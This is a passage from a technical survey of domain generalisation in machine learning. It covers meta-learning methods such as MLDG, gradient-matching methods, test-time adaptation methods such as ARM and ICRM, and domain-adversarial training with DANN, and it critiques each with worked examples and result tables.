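Results from two variants cast some doubt on the explanation based on gradient agreement. One replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that their length no longer matters. If only agreement in direction mattered, this variant should work at least as well, but it averaged 68.4% on PACS and was slow on Mountain Car, needing 312 steps. The other variant penalises the size of the meta-test gradient after the trial step. It beat MLDG on pole lengths, with 175 points, but failed every trial on Mountain Car.

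### Shortcuts that all the training domains share

MLDG suits the synthetic problem because each domain has its own misleading bend, so a step that fits one domain's bend tends to raise the loss on the others. A shortcut that works in all the training domains doesn't have this effect. If cows stand on grass in the photographs, the paintings and the cartoons, then learning from the photographs and paintings to recognise cows by the grass also lowers the loss on the cartoons.

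Colored MNIST shows how strong this effect can be. Consider a linear classifier with one weight on shape and one on colour, each coded as +1 or −1. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to the average of $y\,x$ in each domain. That average is 0.5 for shape in both training domains, and 0.8 and 0.6 for colour. The dot product of the two domains' gradients is therefore proportional to

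$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.73,$$

and colour supplies 0.48 of it. By MLDG's criterion, the domains agree about colour more than they agree about shape.

Later in training, the domains do differ in how much confidence colour deserves, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) exploits this difference with a very large penalty weight. The corresponding weight in MLDG is $\alpha\beta$, which was only 0.0005 in the PACS experiment, and raising $\alpha$ much further would make the trial step too long.

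In their survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) note that effective generalisation often depends on causal relations, which meta-learning may not capture without further assumptions. They also warn that the simulated tasks may not be diverse enough and that the new domain may differ too much from all the training domains.

### Learned penalties and longer sequences

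Two early successors use the simulated shift to learn part of the training loss. MetaReg learns a regulariser, a penalty on the classifier's weights with a separate strength for each weight. It trains a classifier on one domain with the current penalty, measures the loss on another domain, and adjusts the strengths to reduce that loss. It then trains the final model on all the domains with the learned penalty. Feature-Critic learns a small second network that takes the model's features and returns an extra loss. It adjusts this network so that a training step with the extra loss does better on the held-out domain than a step without it.

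Ordinary MLDG pools the domains in the meta-train group, so three training domains with one held out at a time give only three possible splits. Sequential MLDG instead puts the domains in a random order, tests on the second after a step on the first, then tests on the third after a step on the first two, and so on. Three domains have six possible orders and five have 120. Li and colleagues argue that this gives the model more varied practice, but the variety is limited because reordering photographs, paintings and cartoons doesn't add anything like a sketch.

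Their comparison covered two smaller tasks besides PACS, with 20 runs for each method. IXMAS involves recognising human actions filmed by five cameras, with one camera held out.

| Method | IXMAS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| MetaReg | 91.8% | 70.4% |
| MLDG | 91.9% | 72.3% |
| Sequential MLDG | 92.8% | 73.5% |

MetaReg performed slightly worse than pooled training on both tasks, and MLDG performed slightly worse than it on IXMAS. Li and colleagues ran MetaReg themselves, partly because they found the baseline in its original PACS experiment hard to reproduce.

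Sequential MLDG took 73 minutes to train in the PACS timing, even longer than MLDG. A fast version took 11 minutes, the same as pooled training. It copies the weights, updates the copy with an ordinary gradient step on each domain in turn, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the updated copy. The fast version scored 92.7% on IXMAS and 72.8% on VLCS.

The fast version contains no explicit test on a held-out domain, yet it favours agreement too. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two domains at the starting weights. A step on the first domain changes the second domain's gradient to about $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is in the direction opposite to

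$$g_1 + g_2 - \frac{\alpha}{2} \nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2),$$

so it lowers both losses and raises the dot product. If the original weights move all the way to the result instead of part of the way, the method is just stochastic gradient descent with one domain per batch. Some of what MLDG does may therefore be available from ordinary training at no extra cost, simply by not mixing domains within a batch.

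### Matching gradients directly

A method can also encourage gradients to agree without splitting the domains into groups. Fish adds a reward for the average dot product between the gradients of every pair of domains. To avoid second derivatives, it uses essentially the same procedure as fast sequential MLDG. AND-mask is stricter and updates a weight only if the domains' gradients for it mostly have the same sign. In the earlier example with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, it would update only the first weight. Fishr penalises differences between domains in the variance of their gradients across examples.

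*Meta Curvature-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies averaged over five image datasets, from PACS to DomainNet. ERM and Fish both averaged 63.9%, AND-mask 63.3% and Fishr 65.7%. Most of Fishr's advantage over ERM comes from TerraIncognita, a dataset of camera-trap images, where Fishr scored 53.6% and ERM 46.1%.

Fish also showed no advantage in a test on text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on texts from two sources, with about 20% positive examples in one and 80% in the other, then reversed these shares at test. The tasks were finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting deaths from hospital notes and recognising hate speech. Averaged over the three tasks, worst-group accuracy was 57% for ERM and 56% for Fish. Discarding training examples until both sources had the same share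 of positives raised this average to 65%.

A simple model that only counts words can explain Fish's failure here. Words that occur mainly in the source with many positives become a shortcut to the positive label. But if a word never occurs in the other source, that source's gradient for it is zero, so the word adds nothing to the dot product of the two sources' gradients. Gradient matching then does nothing to discourage the shortcut, while balancing the two sources removes the correlation that created it.

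Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, object more broadly that the dominant gradient direction often comes from spurious features, so aligning gradients with it can strengthen the shortcut, as in the calculation for Colored MNIST. Their optimiser, GENIE, tries to stop a few weights from dominating the updates. For each weight, it estimates how strong the gradient is compared with its noise, and rescales the update so that all weights contribute about equally to generalisation. It ignores domain labels and averaged 66.9% on the five image datasets, against 63.3% for ERM with the Adam optimiser. This gain is large, but it does not test the objection directly, since more even updates could help for other reasons.

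### IRM inside MAML, and flatter minima

IRM also has two levels, because checking its constraint means fitting a classifier in each training domain. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) handles them with MAML's two loops instead of the usual gradient penalty. The inner loop adapts the model to each domain separately, which mostly changes the classifier, and the outer loop updates the shared weights on the sum of the losses after adaptation. The paper presents this as closer to the original IRM problem than the penalty is, but the inner loop's gradient steps may not reach the optimal classifier. A better solver also would not answer Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection about having too few domains.

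More recent work combines the trial step with a search for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The hope is that a model in a flat region will also tolerate a change in the data. The method of Chen and colleagues, MeCAM, minimises

$$f(\theta) + a\,[f(\theta + \delta) - f(\theta)] + b\,[m(\theta - \delta) - f(\theta)],$$

where $f$ is the training loss, $\delta$ is a short step in the direction that raises it fastest, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The first bracket measures how sharply the loss rises uphill. The second takes a trial step downhill, as MLDG does, and evaluates the new weights with $m$, the loss on altered versions of the same images. These come from MixStyle, a technique that mixes the visual styles of different images inside the network. MeCAM can thus generate new simulated shifts in every batch, and does not depend on having many domains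 to hold out.

It averaged 66.6% on the five image datasets, 2.7 points above ERM. Much of this may have little to do with meta-learning, since a method called SAGM, which seeks flat minima without any simulated shift, reached 65.7%. The ERM figure also comes from earlier publications and not from a fresh run alongside MeCAM. (A later section compares ERM with MLDG and other methods under a common protocol.)

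*Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* makes a similar criticism. MLDG computes its update along a single path, from the original weights to the trial weights, without using the loss at nearby points. The paper's method perturbs this path so that nearby points are considered, with only as much computation as a first-order method.

### Simulated shifts and real ones in fake speech

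Whether the simulated shift resembles the real one matters at least as much as the algorithm. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, studied this with detectors of computer-generated speech, treating each generation method as a domain. They first trained detectors on one method and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell as low as 40.4% between some pairs of methods but stayed high between others, so holding out one method from a high-accuracy pair would simulate hardly any shift.

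Qin and colleagues then trained two MLDG models with the same meta-train group. One model's meta-test group was similar to the meta-train group, and the other's was very different. On a separate test collection, the first model scored 67.1% and the second 95.0%. The researchers conclude that meta-learning needs a strong simulated shift.

The comparison is weak because the very different meta-test group came from the training part of ASVspoof 2019, and the test collection was the development part of the same dataset. MLDG also trains on the meta-test group, so the second model had learned from data much closer to the test data. A model trained on the same data by pooling might have improved just as much, but the experiment did not include one.

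A strong simulated shift can also make the meta-train and meta-test gradients conflict. With the very different meta-test group, they conflicted in over 43% of training steps, so adding them together partly cancelled the progress on each. In their main experiments, Qin and colleagues compared MLDG with pooled training on the same 12 domains (six generation methods and noisier copies of each). Across two kinds of detector and three test sets, MLDG had the higher error rate in five of the six comparisons.

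MLDG did better with 22 domains from three datasets, beating pooled training on six of eight test sets. The gains were mostly small. For example, error fell from 6.7% to 6.5% on In-the-Wild, a set of recordings made under uncontrolled conditions. The two losses were on test sets that resembled the training data, where simulating a shift helps less. More domains seem to help, but the two experiments also used different detectors, and Qin and colleagues note that their results still need repeating with several random seeds.

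Their own remedy is to edit the meta-test gradient whenever it conflicts with the meta-train gradient:

$$\nabla G \;\leftarrow\; \nabla G - \frac{\nabla G \cdot \nabla F}{\|\nabla F\|^2}\, \nabla F.$$

In the example with $\nabla F = (1, 2)$ and $\nabla G = (1, -1)$, this turns $\nabla G$ into $(1.2, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\nabla F$ and so no longer opposes it. Because gradients from small batches are noisy, the best versions use a running average of $\nabla F$ to detect and remove conflicts. One of these lowered the error on In-the-Wild to 4.7%. Protecting the meta-test gradient instead raised the error on some test sets, in one case to 20.4%, compared with 19.2% for pooled training.

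This is an odd fix for MLDG, which holds out domains so that they can counteract what the model learns from the others. The edited gradient can no longer oppose the meta-train step. It can only add movement in directions that, to first order, don't change the meta-train loss.

### A trial in intensive care

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested MLDG on the intensive-care records described earlier. They trained on three of the four sources and tested on the fourth. The tasks were to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC for ordinary pooled training, then for MLDG.

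| Task | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU (US) | MIMIC (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.819 / 0.825 | 0.791 / 0.801 | 0.827 / 0.820 | 0.833 / 0.837 |
| Kidney injury | 0.856 / 0.840 | 0.683 / 0.682 | 0.804 / 0.743 | 0.835 / 0.825 |
| Sepsis | 0.742 / 0.731 | 0.746 / 0.726 | 0.711 / 0.711 | 0.787 / 0.778 |

MLDG scored higher than pooled training in three of the 12 cases, all for predicting death, and lower in eight. Its largest gain was 0.010 and its largest loss 0.061. Fishr, the strongest of the gradient-matching methods on images, did much worse on these records. It scored lower than pooled training in 11 cases, with sepsis scores between 0.56 and 0.62. The exception was kidney injury in Switzerland, where it raised the score from 0.683 to 0.730.

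With three training sources, MLDG can simulate only a handful of shifts. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with more sources, some of these methods might consistently beat ordinary training, but more sources help ordinary training too. The same paper cites earlier work that divided eICU's hospitals into US regions and found that ordinary models already transferred well between regions, which left little for special methods to improve. If meta-learning has an advantage on such data, it may appear only when there are enough hospitals to simulate realistic shifts but too few for a new hospital to resemble one in the training set.

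## Meta-learning that adapts the model at test time

MLDG trains one set of weights to work in every domain, but for some problems no such weights exist. One writer's "2" can have the same shape as another writer's "a", and a model given only the shape must label both the same. Other characters by the same writer, even unlabelled, can resolve the ambiguity because they show how that person writes.

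*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to adapt to a batch of unlabelled inputs from a new domain. The method, ARM, needs no data from that domain during training, but it needs some before it can make good predictions. Strict domain generalisation allows no data from the new domain at either stage, a difference that *Meta-TTT* (2024) also stresses. The methods in this section therefore use more information than ERM or MLDG, so their scores are not directly comparable with the scores of those two methods.

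### An adaptation step inside the loss

ARM combines a prediction model $g$, with weights $\theta$, and an adaptation rule $h$, which may have weights $\phi$ of its own. The rule takes $K$ unlabelled inputs and returns adjusted weights $\theta'$. Training minimises the loss after the adjustment:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_k, y_k) \sim P_d} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(g(x_k; \theta'), y_k) \right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K; \phi).$$

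At each training step, ARM picks a training domain $d$ at random, draws a labelled batch from it, computes $\theta'$ from the inputs alone, and then uses the labels to update $\theta$ and $\phi$. At test time it computes $\theta'$ in the same way and uses it to predict. Because ARM adapts without labels, it can use the same examples to adapt and to measure the loss, whereas MAML needs separate examples for each, since it could otherwise memorise the labels.

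Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptation rules. One of them, ARM-CML (contextual meta-learning), uses a small context network to turn each input into a vector, then gives the prediction model the batch's average vector as an extra input.

ARM-BN has no $\phi$ and relies on batch normalisation. At test time, networks with batch normalisation normally use running averages of the mean and variance from training. ARM-BN instead recomputes the mean and variance on the test batch, and it trains on single-domain batches so that the weights suit this procedure.

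ARM-LL learns a loss that needs no labels. A second network computes this loss from the model's outputs, and the model takes one gradient step to reduce it before predicting.

### Meta-training or just a test batch?

The experiments used four image tasks and batches of 50 images. Rotated MNIST has 14 rotation angles, some of them rare in training. FEMNIST contains characters from 262 training writers and 35 new ones. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain photographs degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions, with 56 types in training and 22 different ones at test.

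An ordinary ERM network can also recompute its normalisation statistics on a test batch, without meta-training. Comparing this network with ARM-BN separates the benefit of adapting to the batch from the benefit of meta-training the network to adapt. The table gives accuracy on the worst test domain.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with test-batch statistics | ARM-BN | ARM-CML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 74.3% | 75.1% | 82.8% | 88.7% |
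| FEMNIST | 62.9% | 66.9% | 72.6% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 49.6% | 62.5% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 19.3% | 23.9% | 27.7% | 21.4% |

Using test-batch statistics alone accounts for over half of ARM-BN's gain over ERM on the two corruption datasets, about two-fifths on FEMNIST and a tenth on Rotated MNIST. For average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the share is about 86%, as ERM scored 69.8%, test-batch statistics raised this to 79.4%, and ARM-BN reached 80.9%.

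The Rotated MNIST result probably overstates the benefit of meta-training, because ARM samples every angle equally often while ERM seldom samples the rare ones. Ordinary training with equal sampling reached 80.2%, so most of ARM-BN's advantage there may come from sampling rather than adaptation. It is harder to attribute ARM-CML's 88.7% to sampling.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the context network on batches that mixed the domains. Its worst-domain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 47.8%, slightly below ERM and 20 points below ARM-CML. This makes sense because the average of a mixed batch hardly changes from one batch to the next, so it gives the model almost no useful information.

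Zhang and colleagues chose the four tasks because adaptation seemed likely to help. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), ARM averaged 56.7% and ERM 58.1% on the five standard image datasets from PACS to DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues point out that in such benchmarks the relation between input and label varies less, and that there are only a handful of domains, compared with tens or hundreds in their own.

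### Domain embeddings

Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, train two networks in sequence. The first learns to place images from the same domain close together. In training, it averages the feature vectors of a few images from each domain and learns to match other images to their domain's average. After training, the average over a domain's images serves as that domain's embedding. The second network receives each image together with its domain's embedding and learns the labels by ERM. For a new domain, the first network computes the embedding from unlabelled images, and neither network needs retraining.

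Their main test was Geo-YFCC, a collection of 1.1 million photographs from 62 countries, with 40 countries for training and 15 for testing. Accuracy in new countries rose from 22.4% with ERM to 23.4%. It fell to 21.3% when the classifier received the embedding of a random other country, so the classifier does use the embedding. But averaging the ERM model's own features gave 23.0%, so the specially trained embedding added only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy dropped only when the embedding came from fewer than 50 images.

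The method averaged 64.1% accuracy on the five standard datasets, against 62.9% for ERM, and improved most on DomainNet, which has the most domains. These datasets have so few domains that Dubey and colleagues had to blend images from different domains to create extra ones for the embedding network.

### Unlabelled examples as context

An average can hide the one earlier example that would have helped. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, keep the individual examples by using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), draws a sequence of examples from one training domain and predicts each label from the current input and the unlabelled inputs before it:

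$$\hat{y}_j = h(x_j;\, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}).$$

At test time, the context grows as inputs arrive, and no weights change. This resembles how a language model adjusts to its prompt. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) treats in-context learning as domain generalisation, in which a model maps the distribution of the context to a prediction rule.

In theory, ICRM without context behaves like ERM. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of a model given the domain $E$, provided the context is eventually enough to infer whatever about the domain matters for the input. Being given the domain lowers the loss only if $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$, that is, if the domain contains information about the label that the input lacks.

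Gupta and colleagues argue that adaptation can also find an invariant rule. Suppose $y = \alpha x_1 + \beta \mu_2 + \text{noise}$, where $\mu_2$ is the average of a second input $x_2$ in the current domain. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, ERM on those two inputs estimates $\alpha$ incorrectly. Adding $\mu_2$ as a third input corrects the estimate, and the resulting rule holds in every domain. Summary statistics fixed the regression of Reddy and colleagues, described earlier, in a similar way.

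The table gives average accuracy on new domains with no context and with 100 unlabelled examples. Camelyon17 is the tumour-detection task from WILDS. The last column gives results for a version of ICRM trained on sequences that mix the domains.

| Dataset | ERM | ARM, 0 / 100 | ICRM, 0 / 100 | ICRM trained on mixed domains, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 49.5% / 84.6% | 78.7% / 87.8% | 80.9% |
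| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 36.5% / 95.5% | 93.6% / 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 61.2% / 59.7% | 92.0% / 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 30.8% / 31.0% | 38.3% / 39.2% | 39.3% |

On the first two datasets, ICRM behaves as the theory predicts. It performs close to ERM without context, improves as context is added, and does worse when trained on mixed sequences. ARM also depends on context, but more heavily, and its performance collapses without any.

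On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, ICRM has nearly all of its advantage before it has seen any context, and mixing the domains in training makes no difference, so the advantage cannot come mainly from knowledge of the new domain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The transformer alone does not explain the advantage, because the same architecture without context scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17 and 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C. However, 50.1% is about what guessing gives on a two-class task, so this baseline may have failed to train.

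### Adapting large pretrained models

Recent work starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, leave CLIP unchanged and add a small side network that turns 16 unlabelled images into a description of the domain. They tested it on DomainNet and four WILDS tasks. The table covers two of the WILDS tasks, iWildCam (camera-trap pictures of animals) and FMoW (land use in satellite images). The score for iWildCam is macro-F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and gives rare and common species equal weight.

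| Training | iWildCam, macro-F1 | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation module, mixed batches | 33.2 | 36.0% |
| Adaptation module, mixed batches | 32.8 | 36.0% |
| Adaptation module, one domain at a time | 35.2 | 40.9% |

The module didn't help until training simulated its use. This is better evidence for meta-training than a comparison between whole systems, but it doesn't show that the full system beats good ordinary training. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) tuned the learning rate of an ERM baseline on the same version of CLIP, and the baseline also reached 35.2 on iWildCam without using any images from the new cameras.

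Their own method trains a network that takes 16 unlabelled images and directly outputs a small correction to CLIP's weights. Its better version scored 39.2 on iWildCam, and 46.5% on FMoW's worst region compared with 39.4% for ERM. It kept 97% of its iWildCam score with four images, but only 87% with one, or about 34.0, which is below ERM.

Training on more domains helped a great deal. In another version of the method, going from 53 to 212 training cameras raised macro-F1 by 11.4 points. Adding another 1,264 cameras, whose labels the benchmark normally hides, raised it from 37.8 to 44.4. More cameras also meant more pictures, so not all of the improvement comes from variety. But when the model adapted using images from the wrong camera, its score hardly changed as training cameras were added, which suggests that it was mainly getting better at adapting.

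### When the batch misleads

Because the model depends on the batch, adapting it to the wrong images can make it perform worse. When Kamakshidasan and colleagues adapted their better version to images from the wrong camera, its score fell by 23.5 points, far more than the 4 points it had gained over ERM.

A mixed batch can do similar damage. If half the scans come from a bright scanner and half from a dark one, the average brightness describes neither. The mix of labels also matters, because if every scan in a batch shows a tumour, subtracting the batch average may remove part of the evidence for it. A clinic that sends one scan at a time has no batch. ARM can build up its context gradually, and came close to full accuracy within 10 images on Rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C, but its earliest predictions have little context. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) found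 on synthetic data that domains that look alike require larger batches.

Adaptation without meta-training can fail badly. Gupta and colleagues also tested TENT, which adjusts an ordinary network to make its predictions on test inputs more confident. With 100 examples, TENT raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.9% to 89.4% but lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 31.7% to 2.1%.

A batch can also reveal the label. In Waterbirds, each of the four groups contains only one kind of bird, so a model that receives batches from a single group could score well by learning to give the whole batch the same label. Zhang and colleagues avoided such benchmarks.

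### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

ARM relies on the inputs containing information about the rule from input to label, so the batch doesn't help if the inputs and the rule vary independently across domains. In Colored MNIST, the inputs do contain this information. Colour matches the digit's shape in 70% and 65% of images in the two training domains, but in only 30% of those in the test domain. Given 50 unlabelled test images, a model could detect that about 15 match, instead of the 34 or so expected from the training domains. If it then reversed its colour rule, it would be right 90% of the time, compared with at most 75% from shape alone.

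Those two training domains contain no example of the reversal, though, because following colour is the best rule in both. A model trained on the 90% and 10% domains could learn it. ARM-CML clearly beat ERM on the DomainBed version of Colored MNIST, and Zhang and colleagues think this kind of adaptation is why.

A theorem by Gupta and colleagues has the same limit. They assume each of the two classes forms a bell-shaped cluster whose position and spread depend on the domain. Unlabelled data can reveal the clusters, but not which label belongs to which cluster. The theorem guarantees that some in-context learner predicts optimally when the new domain is closer to a training domain than to any training domain with its labels swapped. If the labels have swapped, the learner confidently gives each cluster the wrong label.

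Retrieving labelled examples doesn't solve distribution shift if the examples come from the source domain. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses models that look up similar source examples for each query. When the source and target domains label inputs differently, part of the error remains, and no learning rule that uses only source examples can avoid it in every case.

### Shifts in the distribution of tasks

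Meta-learning treats whole domains or tasks as its training examples. ARM minimises the average loss over training domains, so its guarantee applies to new domains drawn from the same distribution as the training domains. This is empirical risk minimisation applied to domains, and it can also fail when the test domain comes from a different distribution. For example, a model trained to adapt to hundreds of mild changes in lighting may adapt badly to fog.

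Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, address this for meta-learners such as MAML, which adapt from a few labelled examples. They describe each task $\tau$ by a few numbers, such as the height and phase of a sine wave that the model has to fit. Training usually draws these numbers from a fixed distribution $p_0$, often a uniform one. Wang and colleagues add a second network, with weights $\varphi$, that shifts the distribution towards tasks on which the learner does badly:

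$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\varphi}\,[L_\tau(\theta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\varphi) \le \delta.$$

Here $L_\tau(\theta)$ is the loss on task $\tau$ after adaptation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large if $p_\varphi$ gives too little probability to tasks that are common under $p_0$, which stops the second network from concentrating on a few impossible tasks. They report better adaptation when the proportions of tasks change. The trainer still has to choose the numbers that describe a task and the size of the shift $\delta$, so training never includes changes that those numbers cannot express, such as a square wave in place of a sine wave.

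## Adversarial learning of features that hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain during training, whereas adaptive risk minimisation uses them afterwards. It learns features that look the same in the old and new domains, so that a classifier fitted to the old domain should also work on the new one. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues designed it for domain adaptation, with a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain (*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, 2015). Other researchers later applied it to domain generalisation.

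### Three networks and a reversed gradient

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. A feature extractor, with weights $\theta_f$, turns each input into a list of features. A label classifier, with weights $\theta_y$, predicts the label from those features. A discriminator, with weights $\theta_d$, predicts from the same features which domain the input came from. Training looks for

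$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\; \max_{\theta_d}\; L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \gamma\, L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d),$$

where $L_y$ is the cross-entropy of the label predictions on source examples and $L_d$ is the cross-entropy of the domain predictions on examples from both domains. The discriminator's updates lower $L_d$. The extractor's updates raise it while keeping $L_y$ low, and $\gamma$ sets the balance.

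A *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the discriminator lets ordinary gradient descent train all three parts at once. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\gamma$ in the backward pass.

Suppose the source scans are darker than the target scans. The extractor outputs two features, tumour shape multiplied by a weight $w_1$ and brightness multiplied by a weight $w_2$. The label classifier puts weight $v$ on shape, and the discriminator puts weight $u$ on brightness. All four weights start at 1. The next training example is a source scan with a tumour (shape $+1$) and a dark image (brightness $-1$). The classifier and the discriminator each give the correct answer a probability of 73%. With a step size of 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, the label loss raises $v$ and $w_1$ to 1.027, and the domain loss raises $u$ to 1.027. The domain loss would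 also raise $w_2$, since a stronger brightness signal makes the domain easier to predict. The reversal layer flips that gradient, so $w_2$ falls to 0.973, and over many such steps brightness fades from the features.

DANN follows from the Ben-David bound, under which target error is at most source error plus a divergence term plus the joint error $\lambda$. If the best discriminator misclassifies a share $\varepsilon$ of examples, with equal numbers from each domain, the estimated divergence is $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. This is 2 when the discriminator is always right and 0 when it can only guess. DANN is therefore trained to lower source error and divergence together. The training objective does not include $\lambda$, which depends on the learned features, so training can increase $\lambda$.

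Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on pairs of image datasets. These datasets included MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Training on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
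| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's 25% accuracy when transferring from MNIST to SVHN, the harder direction. On Amazon reviews, average accuracy across transfers between four kinds of product rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

One result on the review data fits the theory poorly. An older method that learns to reconstruct corrupted text raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 80.3%, even though its features made the domains easier to tell apart. Adding DANN to those features raised accuracy by one more point.

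### Why training can be unstable

Two sets of updates that push a loss in opposite directions need not converge. In the simplest such game, one player changes $w$ to lower the product $uw$ and the other changes $u$ to raise it. The equilibrium is $u = w = 0$, but if both players take gradient steps of size $\mu$ at the same time, $u^2 + w^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \mu^2$ at every step, so $u$ and $w$ spiral away from the equilibrium.

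In DANN, a confident discriminator also sends back almost no gradient, as in gradient starvation, so the extractor gets the least guidance when the domains are easiest to tell apart. An outlier can instead produce a gradient large enough to destabilise training. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes capping the gradient as a remedy. Ganin and colleagues raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1, so that the discriminator's noisy early predictions had little influence on the features.

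### Aligning only the training domains

In domain generalisation, the discriminator predicts which *training* domain an example came from. Its error estimates how much the training domains differ from one another, but not from the new domain. An extractor could learn to hide the differences between three hospitals' scanners and still produce quite different features for scans from a fourth.

More training domains should reduce this risk. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, analysed what happens as their number $k$ grows. They assumed that there are $N$ possible domains and that the training domains are random draws from these, so the same domain can appear several times under different names. For given features $\phi$, they added up the discriminator's chances of correctly naming each training domain. As $k$ grows, the highest total it can reach approaches

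$$\sup_{\zeta,\, A_1, \dots, A_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr_{x \sim P_i}\left[\zeta(\phi(x)) \in A_i\right],$$

where $\zeta$ is the discriminator's internal layer and the regions $A_1, \dots, A_N$ divide up its output space. The sum has only $N$ terms because no discriminator can tell repeated draws of one domain apart. It equals $N$ if each domain's features occupy a region of their own, and 1 if the domains all look the same to the discriminator. With enough draws, hiding the training domains therefore amounts to hiding all $N$ domains. The result does not cover a domain outside that set.

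Deng and colleagues also give a worst-case guarantee. Suppose every possible domain is within a divergence $\delta$ of some domain that is drawn with probability at least $p$. Then, apart from sampling error, the error in any domain is at most $2/p$ times the average training error, plus $\delta$. With $p = 0.1$ and a training error of 1%, the limit is 20% plus $\delta$.

This guarantee is weak support for adversarial training because it holds for every classifier and every set of features, including those that ERM learns. As stated, it also has a gap, because the divergence compares only inputs and so cannot detect a rare domain with swapped labels, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

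In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial method's accuracy on a new synthetic domain rose from 90.6% with four training domains to 95.6% with ten. A random forest, which has no adversary, improved more on the same data, from 79.4% to 89.0%. In a second synthetic task, the adversarial method gained 7.3 points and the random forest 3.3. Each extra domain added 5,000 examples, so some of these gains may come from the amount of data. The experiments did not include the same network trained without its discriminator, which would have been the most useful comparison.

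### When label frequencies differ

Suppose 20% of scans show a tumour in one hospital and 80% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them will report tumours in the same share $r$ of scans at each hospital. The error rate is at least $|r - 0.2|$ in the first hospital and $|r - 0.8|$ in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points. A classifier with access to the original scans might have made no errors.

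Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general lower bound, which also covers partly aligned features. For two classes, with $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ as the source and target error rates,

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right]^2,$$

provided the bracket is not negative. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the label distributions, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ the feature distributions.

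The proof uses the distances from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, from those to the predicted target labels, and from those to the true target labels. By the triangle inequality, these three distances add up to at least $d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T)$. The first and last are at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$. The middle one is at most $d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)$, because the predictions depend only on the features.

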